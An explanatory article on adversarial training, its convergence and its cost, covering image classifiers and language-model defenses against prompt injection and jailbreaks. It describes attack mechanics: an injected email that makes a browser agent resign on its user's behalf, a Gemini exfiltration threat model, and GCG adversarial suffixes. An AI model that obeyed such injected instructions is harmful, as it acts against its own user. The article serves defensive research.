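# Adversarial training: whether it is guaranteed to converge, and why it often needs many costly rounds of retraining

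## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more robust against deliberate attack. A developer searches for inputs on which the model fails, trains it on those inputs with the correct answers, and then searches again, because the retrained model usually still fails on some inputs. Researchers first tried the method on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, and AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. An early OpenAI explainer called it a "brute force solution", which is a fair description of a single round. Whether the rounds ever end is harder to answer, and depends on what counts as an end.

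### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen, within set limits, so that the model fails on it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They computed slight changes to the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had classified correctly. A person could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet now classified every picture in their published sample as an ostrich. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

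Random noise does much less harm. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified about half the digits correctly when noise made them barely readable, but none when the digits had far smaller changes computed to fool it. The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and a theoretical paper of 1988. Definitions have since varied. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term as a co-author of the 2013 paper, prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the input isn't a picture.

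Language models have a similar problem. A model that reads a user's email receives the user's request and the text of the messages in one stream, and it does not reliably separate instructions it should follow from text it should only process. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the text, a technique called prompt injection. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, file or message that the model will later read, and direct if the attacker is the user and types them in. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the restrictions on what the model may produce.

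OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and send messages for its user. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email while working on the task, follows the instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf.

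To train against attacks like these, a developer first has to define which attacks count. This definition, called the threat model, covers what the attacker can change, what they know, and what they can query. In the ostrich case, the attacker can alter any pixel a little. The attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, whereas a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A threat model for prompt injection needs more detail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines one for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The attacker cannot change the user's request but can plant text in data that the model retrieves. They may know roughly what the user will ask, but not the private information they want to steal. They see the model's outputs and, in a stronger variant, something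 about its output probabilities. The attack succeeds if the model makes a particular function call, such as sending an email to the attacker, that contains the private information in the right format.

### The objective, and the standard attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

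$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\,\text{from}\,\mathcal{D}}{\operatorname{average}}\;\Bigl(\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr)$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula averages over pairs of an input x and its correct label y, drawn from the distribution 𝒟. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from 𝒮, the set of changes that the threat model allows. For images, 𝒮 usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. The loss L grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

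The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given model and input, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The robust loss is the average of these worst-case losses, and the outer minimisation is the developer's problem of choosing θ to make it small. Developers don't have access to the whole distribution, so in practice they average over a finite training set. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) defines the robust loss this way. A model's robust loss can be low on the training set but much higher on the distribution.

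If the robust loss were close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the model on the data in question, whatever algorithm the attacker used to search for one. But the maximum in the robust loss is hard to compute for a deep network. The loss has many separate peaks as δ varies, and an attack that climbs one of them may miss a higher one. Any practical attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the robust loss.

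The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x^{t},\,y)\right)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrate the attack. They allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and ran seven steps of size α = 2. A pixel with brightness 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts from a random point in that range, say 125. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (∇ₓL), which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It uses only the gradient's sign, so if brightening raises the loss, the pixel moves up by 2 to 127. Another step in the same direction would take it to 129, outside the limit,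 so the projection Π puts it back to 128. All the pixels move at once, and the attack recomputes the gradient after every step because the best direction shifts as the picture changes.

After the attack, the developer holds the altered picture fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on it. Mądry and colleagues justified this update with Danskin's theorem, a result on the slopes of functions defined by a maximum, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* later gave a counterexample to the corollary they drew from it. Running seven attack steps before every update makes adversarial training take several times as much computation as ordinary training.

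To test how closely PGD approximates the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. The results are decent evidence for that conjecture within the 𝒮 they tested, but, as they acknowledged, a rare, much higher peak could still exist. The results also have no bearing on changes outside 𝒮. Their MNIST network, trained for changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply soon after the attack exceeded that size.

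### Attacks at every step, or attacks in batches

Developers run the loop in two forms. In the per-step form, they attack the current model at every gradient step, use the resulting adversarial examples for one small update, and discard them. Each round takes a fraction of a second, and a training run contains many thousands of rounds. In the batch form, they collect many successful attacks on a finished model, add them to the training data, and retrain, so a round can take weeks.

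Charles and colleagues describe the per-step and batch forms of adversarial training with one template. Each round computes attacks on the current model, adds them to a store of all earlier attacks, and updates the model using a rule that takes the model, the original data and the store as inputs. The template gives the per-step form when the rule is a single gradient step on the newest attacks, and the batch form when the rule refits the model to everything in the store.

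The earliest experiment, by Szegedy and colleagues, falls between the two. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training set, and continually replaced a random part of it with new attacks on the current network. They likened this to hard-negative mining, an established practice in computer vision of finding the examples a model gets wrong, giving them more weight, and training again. Their small network reached an error below 1.2% on ordinary MNIST test digits, against about 1.3% for a network of that size trained with careful use of dropout, a standard technique against overfitting. The researchers wanted better generalisation, and the result does not show how well the network withstood new attacks.

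Each attack in that experiment required its own slow optimisation, which kept the method from wide use. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single PGD step of the full size ε. This let them generate new attacks at every training step, and they trained on an equally weighted average of the loss on clean digits and the loss on attacked ones. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues then replaced the one-step attack with PGD, trained on the attacked pictures alone, and supplied the min-max objective that most later theory starts from.

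The batch form is more common with language models, and it grew out of red-teaming. NIST defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often using an attacker's methods. Red-teaming alone doesn't change the model, so in adversarial training the developer also trains the model on what the red team found.

Shi and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5. They first generated a varied set of conversations in which the model uses tools and handles private information. They then ran several automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful injections, and inserted these into the conversations. Because a language model needs an example of the right response, they produced one for each successful attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and filtered out any response that still followed the injected instructions. Image classifiers don't need this step, since an altered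 picture keeps the correct label of the original. The team fine-tuned the model on the resulting data and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI's procedure has elements of both forms. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside a group of defender models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and completing their original task. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3, so in that sequence one round corresponds to one release.

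The objective is also different for prompt injection. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees each picture and tailors a change to it. The Gemini attacker has to write one text that works on many users without seeing their requests or secrets, so the maximum is outside the average. This attacker is weaker in principle, since choosing a separate attack for each input always does at least as well. The search is also harder in practice, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts and an attacker with black-box access has no gradient to follow.

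### Four meanings of "converge"

People who write about adversarial training use "converge" for at least four different things:

1. The parameters stop changing. From one round to the next θ moves less and less, and it approaches a fixed value.
2. The robust loss on the training data reaches a minimum, or at least a stationary point, where no small change to θ lowers it to first order.
3. The attack search comes up empty. The developer runs the search against the current model and finds no allowed input on which it fails.
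4. Fresh attackers stop gaining or losing ground. The success of attackers who played no part in the training, measured on new inputs against the finished model, stops falling or reaches zero.

The system's users care about the fourth. Most theorems concern the first two. If a red team finds nothing more, that is evidence only of the third.

A small example shows that training can converge and still leave the model open to attack. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, that every class A input is below −1 and every class B input is above 1, and that the attacker can shift an input by up to 1. A model with its threshold at 0 withstands every attack. Now suppose that the training set has only two points, −3 from class A and 5 from class B. The attacker can move them no closer together than −2 and 4, so any threshold between those values classifies both correctly. The robust loss on the training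 data is then zero, if we count 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If training ends with the threshold at 1, halfway between the two points, the model also has the largest possible margin. The loss is at its minimum, the search finds no successful attack on the training points, and there is no reason to change the threshold further, so training has converged in senses 1, 2 and 3. But the attacker can shift any new class B input between 1 and 2 below the threshold, for example from 1.5 to 0.5, and the model will assign it to class A, which a threshold of 0 would have prevented.

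The same example shows how the first two senses differ. The threshold could wander between −2 and 4 for ever without raising the robust loss, so the loss can settle while the parameters do not. Conversely, a developer can make the parameters settle by shrinking the training steps fast enough, whatever the loss is doing. A settled model may still not be useful. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks converged to giving the same answer for every picture, which no attack can change but which is worthless for telling pictures apart.

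Real networks show the same kind of gap as the two-point example. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training pictures fall steadily, which they took as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. On test pictures, however, the network was right 87.3% of the time without an attack but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The falling loss does not prove that training had reached a stationary point, so this example matches sense 2 only loosely.

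A search that finds no successful attack is the weakest evidence of the four, because the result depends so much on how the search is done. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle those attacks but had no robustness against PGD. Shi and colleagues met the same problem with Gemini 2.5. They first tested the retrained model on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate, here the share of prompts on which the injection worked, fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran their attack algorithms again, this time against Gemini 2.5. In a scenario involving calendar events, the best injection from one of these searches worked in 94.6% of cases, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. They wrote that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

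The same caution applies to OpenAI's most striking figure, that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-Red supplied attacks for that model's training, so the figure comes close to convergence in sense 3 but doesn't settle whether training has converged in sense 4. The developers themselves doubt that the success rate of fresh attackers will ever reach zero. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Shi and colleagues consider it intractable to enumerate all possible attacks. Both describe the more modest aim of making successful attacks harder and more expensive.

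## How much does each round cost, and can it be made cheaper?

In most adversarial training, finding the attacks costs more than training on them. For the per-step form, the extra cost follows from counting passes through the network. A forward pass runs a batch of pictures through the network and computes the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to get the gradients. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch. PGD needs another pair for every attack step, since it recomputes the gradient each time. With K attack steps, each batch therefore needs about K + 1 pairs instead of one, an estimate that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) also give in *Adversarial Training for Free!* A whole training run costs roughly

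$$E \times B \times (K+1) \times c$$

where E is the number of epochs (full passes through the training set), B is the number of batches in an epoch, and c is the cost of one pair of passes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, or 391 batches of 128. An epoch of ordinary training takes 391 pairs of passes, and an epoch with a seven-step attack takes 3,128, eight times as many.

Some measured times are fairly close to this formula. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed three methods on the same network and graphics card. An epoch took 13 seconds with one pair of passes per batch, 25 with two, and 105 with eight. Other measured times are lower than the formula predicts. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma) used a ten-step attack, for which the formula gives a factor of 11, but training time rose only from 1.1 to 6.8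 hours on one network and from 2.2 to 14.7 on another. This is probably partly because an attack step needs no gradients for the parameters, so its backward pass takes less computation.

Adversarial training can also need more epochs. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes ordinarily and 2,027 minutes with ten-step attacks. The attacks took 1,813 of those minutes. Updating the parameters took the other 214, almost four times as long as the entire ordinary run, which suggests that the adversarial run also used more epochs.

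For the batch form, the total is

$$R \times (\text{search} + \text{checking} + \text{retraining})$$

where R is the number of rounds. Checking means confirming that each attack really works, stays within the threat model, and comes with a correct response to train on. Suppose that a developer wants 2,000 working attacks per round, that each attempt costs 0.01 GPU-hours (hours of one graphics processor's time), and that one attempt in five succeeds. The search then takes 10,000 attempts, or 100 GPU-hours. If checking takes 20 and retraining 300, a round costs 420 GPU-hours, and five rounds cost 2,100.

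That assumes each round takes the same amount of compute, which it won't if the training works. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds by the fifth round, finding 2,000 successful attacks takes 200,000 attempts and 2,000 GPU-hours. The fifth round alone then takes 2,320 GPU-hours, more than all five rounds in the original estimate. Attack methods that use less compute reduce the term in the brackets but not R, and they could increase R if they miss many failures.

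### Recycling gradients

Most attempts to reduce the computation needed for the per-step form cut the number of extra passes. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. Their "free" training updates the model and the attack at the same time, so the attack adds almost no computation. However, each update includes only one attack step. To give the attack more steps, they train on the same batch m times in a row, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant.

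With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), the CIFAR-10 run took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.8%. With m = 2, it was only 33.9%. Repeating batches means the model goes longer without training on the rest of the data, so it may forget some of it. In a test without any attacks, large values of m sharply reduced ordinary accuracy.

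The time saved also depends on how many epochs each method needs. Wong and colleagues sped up several methods in the same two ways, using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. Free training then needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy and seven-step PGD needed 10, but both took about 17.5 minutes.

Another way to reuse gradients relies on the fact that an attack on a picture enters the network only through its first layer. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) analyses a method called YOPO ("you only propagate once"), which runs one full backward pass and then takes several attack steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the gradient. These extra steps take little compute but are inexact, because the rest of the gradient is out of date. Under smoothness assumptions that exclude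 the common ReLU networks, the paper proves an error bound with a term that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. Past some point, adding more of them can make training worse.

### One step from a random start

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack needs only two pairs of passes per batch, but networks trained on it generally did poorly against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point could change this. With ε = 8, their attack first changes each pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8, then takes one step of size 10 and clips the result to the allowed range. A pixel with brightness 120 might move to 115 and then to 125.

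One-step training depends heavily on the random start and the step size. On CIFAR-10, a random start and a step of 10 gave 46.1% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, after 12 minutes of training. Robust accuracy was 0% without the random start, and also 0% with the random start and a step of 16. Seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes, more than five times as long. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, one-step training with ε = 2 reached 43.4% in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach about the same figure.

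A network can withstand PGD merely because its gradients don't lead the attack to changes that would fool it. Wong and colleagues checked two small MNIST networks for this with an exact method that proves whether any allowed change fools the network. For changes of up to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, the method certified 96.8% of digits for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. The robustness was real in that case, but the method is too slow for larger networks.

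### Reusing old attacks and delaying strong ones

Late in training, a model changes little from one epoch to the next, so an attack on the previous epoch's model usually still works. Zheng and colleagues therefore store the change they made to each training picture and start the next epoch's attack from it. One new step per epoch is enough to build up a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack started from scratch.

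Developers usually crop and flip the pictures at random, so a stored change no longer lines up with its picture. Zheng and colleagues undo the crop or flip before storing the change. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. The model also changes quickly early in training, which makes the first attacks useless later, so they discard the stored changes every ten epochs.

With one attack step per batch, training took 134 minutes and reached 51.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Standard ten-step PGD training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.1%. The faster method took only 690 minutes even with ten steps per batch, probably because of a shorter schedule, so taking fewer attack steps explains only part of the fifteenfold speedup. Going from ten steps to one made training a further 5.1 times faster, close to the 11/2 = 5.5 that the formula predicts. *Revisiting and Exploring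 Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that the method also needs memory to store a change for every training picture.

Developers can also save time by using weak attacks at first, or none. Gupta and colleagues tested a finished model on adversarial examples made for its earlier versions, and it classified the earliest ones about as well as unaltered pictures. Those examples took as much computation to make as later ones but seemed to have contributed little to its training. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary training and switch to PGD once the ordinary loss levels off, which cuts training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with similar or better accuracy. Switching after the scheduled drop in the learning rate reduced both ordinary and robust accuracy, so developers can't simply add a few adversarial epochs to a fully trained model.

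Curriculum adversarial training, an earlier method, gradually raises the number of PGD steps, and Wang and colleagues proved convergence for a related schedule. Both were meant to produce better models, and according to Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, neither was reported to save time. They adjust the number of steps in both directions, using a different multi-step attack whose total change to the picture is large when the gradient keeps the same direction from step to step. They halve the number of steps when this change is large, because extra steps would add little, and add two steps when it is small.

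### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0% results in Wong and colleagues' experiments are examples of what they named catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on one-step attacks becomes steadily more robust at first, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within one epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy under the one-step attack would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more robust.

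This happens because a one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original picture and jumps straight to the edge of the allowed range. If the loss is close to linear within that range, this is the best possible attack. But suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original picture, rises to 2 halfway to the edge, and falls to 0.1 at the edge. The one-step attack ends at a loss of 0.1, lower than where it started, while PGD's smaller steps can stop near the peak. A model whose loss has this shape has a low loss on its training attacks but is still easy to fool.

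Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise. When they set it to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

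Small signs appear before the collapse. A 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that these include a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the one-step attack and PGD changed the pictures in increasingly different directions, which measurements taken once per epoch did not show.

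Pan also explains why training does not repair the damage. He compared the collapsed network with a running average of its recent parameters, which was still robust, by moving in a straight line from one to the other. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by about 70%. The training loss therefore has almost no slope to lead gradient descent back to the robust model. Training can look converged in some of the four senses, with a settled loss and a training attack that rarely succeeds, while a different attack succeeds almost every time.

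### Repairs, and the best fast methods in 2026

The simplest fix is to test the model regularly with PGD on a small batch and stop training when its accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues achieved 38.9% robust accuracy this way in a run that would have ended at 0%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 71%, compared with 85% for the full run.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6 to 9, but at ε = 10 robust accuracy was again 0%. The random start seems to help mainly because it makes the changes smaller, and the loss is closer to linear over a smaller distance. When they removed the randomness from the one-step attack and reduced its step from 8 to 7, it worked about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, with early stopping in both cases). Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the attacks more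 varied, but when Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the variety from PGD by forcing every pixel to change by exactly ε, robust accuracy stayed about the same (50.6% against 50.5%).

Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32, but made one-step training about three times slower. The 2025 thesis instead penalises the abnormal examples directly, which adds negligible computation.

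In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty methods using the same small network, 100 epochs of training and no extra data. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, plus those for Pan's later method.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
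|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, with averaged parameters | 50.5% | 117 min |
| Free training | 44.3% | 33 min |
| One step, random start | 43.1% (standard deviation 5.3) | 32 min |
| One step with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier attacks) | 49.9% | 44 min |
| LIET (2025; removes label information) | 50.0% | 43 min |
| Pan's method with parameter resets (2026) | 50.5% | 63 min |

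The best fast methods now come within about half a percentage point of PGD on CIFAR-10, in roughly 40 to 55% of the time. The second row is the fair comparison because the fast methods in the benchmark also use averaged parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, LIET scored 19.9% in less than half the time PGD took to score 19.8%. GradAlign took longer there than PGD, and FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory, about four times as much as plain one-step training.

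Pan's method reverses the collapse by replacing the model's parameters with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without these resets and none of four collapsed with them, though only one of those four needed a reset. Pan acknowledges that four clean runs are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. On one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. The method also doesn't fix plain one-step training, where the average drifts along with the model.

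### Cheaper attacks on language models

Text can't change by small amounts, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads. The attacker can use the gradient to pick replacements that might help, but still has to run the model on many candidates to find out which ones do. *MixAT* (2025) describes one such attack, GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes them to make a harmful answer more likely.

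With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens. An attacker who tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps would test only a tiny fraction of these strings, yet would still need 256,000 forward passes to produce one attack. Repeating this for every example at every training step would require an impractical amount of computation.

The usual way to avoid this is to attack the model's embeddings instead of the text. An embedding is the long list of numbers that a language model converts each token into before processing it. These numbers can change by any amount, so the attacker can use the same kind of attack as for pictures, taking small steps that make the harmful answer more likely. Ten steps take ten pairs of forward and backward passes, so by the K + 1 rule training takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. In the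 example above, the number of forward passes per attack falls from 256,000 to ten.

Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) trained models this way in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* and describe the attacks as "orders of magnitudes more efficient" than searching over text. Their method, CAT, trains the model both to resist the altered embeddings and on ordinary useful data, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The models also became more robust to text attacks, even though training included only embedding attacks. Other researchers make the changes in the model's intermediate layers, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes.

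These methods train on attacks that don't directly match real ones. Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text that someone could type, and a real attacker can add whole paragraphs, which may move the input much further than the training attacks did. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why the robustness still carries over to real attacks. For a simplified model, it proves a bound on the loss under attacks on the original input, and the bound gets tighter as the embedding changes allowed in training get larger. The proof doesn't cover full-size language models.

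*MixAT* combines the two approaches by adding some text attacks to the embedding attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its running time is close to that of CAT. The same overview describes a way to reduce the computation that text attacks need. Theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that training on short added strings also protects against much longer ones. The attack length a model can withstand appears to grow with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple it.

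## How many rounds can be needed?

The total work in the batch form also depends on R, the number of rounds. Worst-case limits on R are easiest to prove when the developer keeps every successful attack and refits the model to all the data each round. A model trained this way never fails on an old attack again, but it can still fail on new ones. How often it does depends heavily on which model the developer picks from the many that fit the data.

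### Picking one candidate, or letting them all vote

Suppose the developer has N candidate models, one of which withstands every attack in the threat model. Each round, the developer picks any candidate that fits all the data so far, and a perfect attacker looks for an input on which it fails. A successful attack rules out that candidate, because every later pick must get the new input right, but it may not rule out any others. No attack rules out the robust candidate, so there can be at most N − 1 successful attacks.

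With a million candidates, that allows 999,999 rounds, and some sets of candidates can take that many. Suppose 999,999 of them each have one weakness that no other candidate shares, and the remaining one is robust. Each attack then removes exactly one candidate, so a developer who happens to pick the robust one last needs all 999,999 rounds. Picking at random would still take about 500,000 rounds on average. Collecting more attacks per round wouldn't help, because each candidate has only one weakness to find.

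The developer can get by with far fewer rounds by using the majority answer of all the remaining candidates on each input. If an attack fools the majority vote, at least half of the remaining candidates gave the wrong answer, and the developer can discard those candidates. Twenty halvings would leave less than one of the million candidates, so the vote can fail at most 19 times, and the search finds nothing by the twentieth round at the latest. In general, the limit is about log₂ N rounds for N candidates. In the example with separate weaknesses, the vote is right from the start, because 999,999 candidates outvote the one that fails. At 420 GPU-hours per round, as in the earlier example, 20 rounds would take 8,400 GPU-hours, and 999,999 rounds would take about 420 million.

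Voting isn't practical for neural networks. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so even the logarithmic bound allows 16 billion rounds, and nobody could run all the surviving networks to count their votes. The comparison is still useful because both cases have the same candidates and attacker, and differ only in how the developer uses the surviving candidates.

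### Exponentially many rounds from two training points

Charles and colleagues proved that picking any model that fits the data can go badly wrong even in a very simple problem. The training set has two points in d-dimensional space, one from each class, on opposite sides of the origin and each at distance γ from it. The model is a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary through the origin, so a single direction w, perpendicular to the boundary, describes it. The margin reaches its maximum, γ, when w lies along the line between the two points.

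The attacker can move each point by up to α, which is less than γ, and always finds the best attack, which is to push the point straight towards the boundary. The developer's refit always classifies both training points and every stored attack correctly. Even so, for any ε no larger than α, the margin can stay at or below ε in every round t up to

$$t \le \frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{(\gamma+\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

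Here ε is a margin, not the size of an attack, and the paper doesn't specify the constant c. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is c(d − 1)/9. If we assume c = 1 for illustration, the margin can stay at 0.5 or less for about 11,000 rounds in 91 dimensions and about 240 million rounds in 181 dimensions.

The proof constructs a long series of bad models, each of which classifies all the earlier attacks correctly. In an example with α = 0.9, each model's direction w has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along the line between the training points and a sideways component at right angles to that line. Every such model has a margin of exactly 0.5, so an attack that moves a point 0.9 towards the boundary leaves it 0.4 on the wrong side. If the next model's sideways component is at right angles to the first model's, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the old attack lies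 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275 on the correct side of the new boundary. The new model therefore fits all the data, but its margin is again only 0.5, so a new attack succeeds.

The developer can repeat this mistake as long as some new direction has a cosine below ε/α with every earlier one, which here means an angle of more than about 56 degrees. Only a few such directions fit in a plane, but in a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to a right angle, so the number that can be far enough apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a spherical code.

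The illustration uses c = 1, but the constants in the paper's proof imply a value of roughly 1/40, at which 11,000 rounds would need about 3,600 dimensions instead of 91. That is still a realistic number, since a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the worst possible choice of model. A developer who always chose the separator with the largest margin would find the ideal direction in the first refit, and no attack would succeed. Charles and colleagues also prove that gradient updates on the attacked points need only polynomially many steps. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for "refit until every stored attack fails", but it does not show how a particular training method will behave.

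### How far each repair reaches

A similar argument works in the space of inputs. Suppose that a model fails everywhere in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, and that each repair fixes only the inputs within a distance r of the attack that prompted it. Every new attack must then lie more than r from all the earlier ones. If we draw a ball of radius r/2 around each attack, these balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2. Comparing the volumes shows that the number of rounds can't exceed

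$$\left(\frac{R+r/2}{r/2}\right)^{d}=\left(1+\frac{2R}{r}\right)^{d}$$

The attacker can also force at least (R/r)<sup>d</sup> rounds, because fewer balls of radius r don't have enough total volume to cover the region. If r is half of R, these formulas give between 4 and 25 rounds in two dimensions, between 1,024 and about 9.8 million in ten, and more than 10<sup>30</sup> in a hundred. But if each repair reaches a distance of 2R, it covers the whole ball, and one round is enough in any number of dimensions. Having many dimensions is therefore a problem only when each repair generalises over a short distance.

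Training examples have the same problem as repairs. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove that adversarial training in balls around the data points needs inefficiently many examples when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space. An attacker can push an input off such a surface in many directions. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) explains why this matters. As the number of those directions grows, the balls around a fixed number of training points cover a fraction approaching zero of the region that needs protection.

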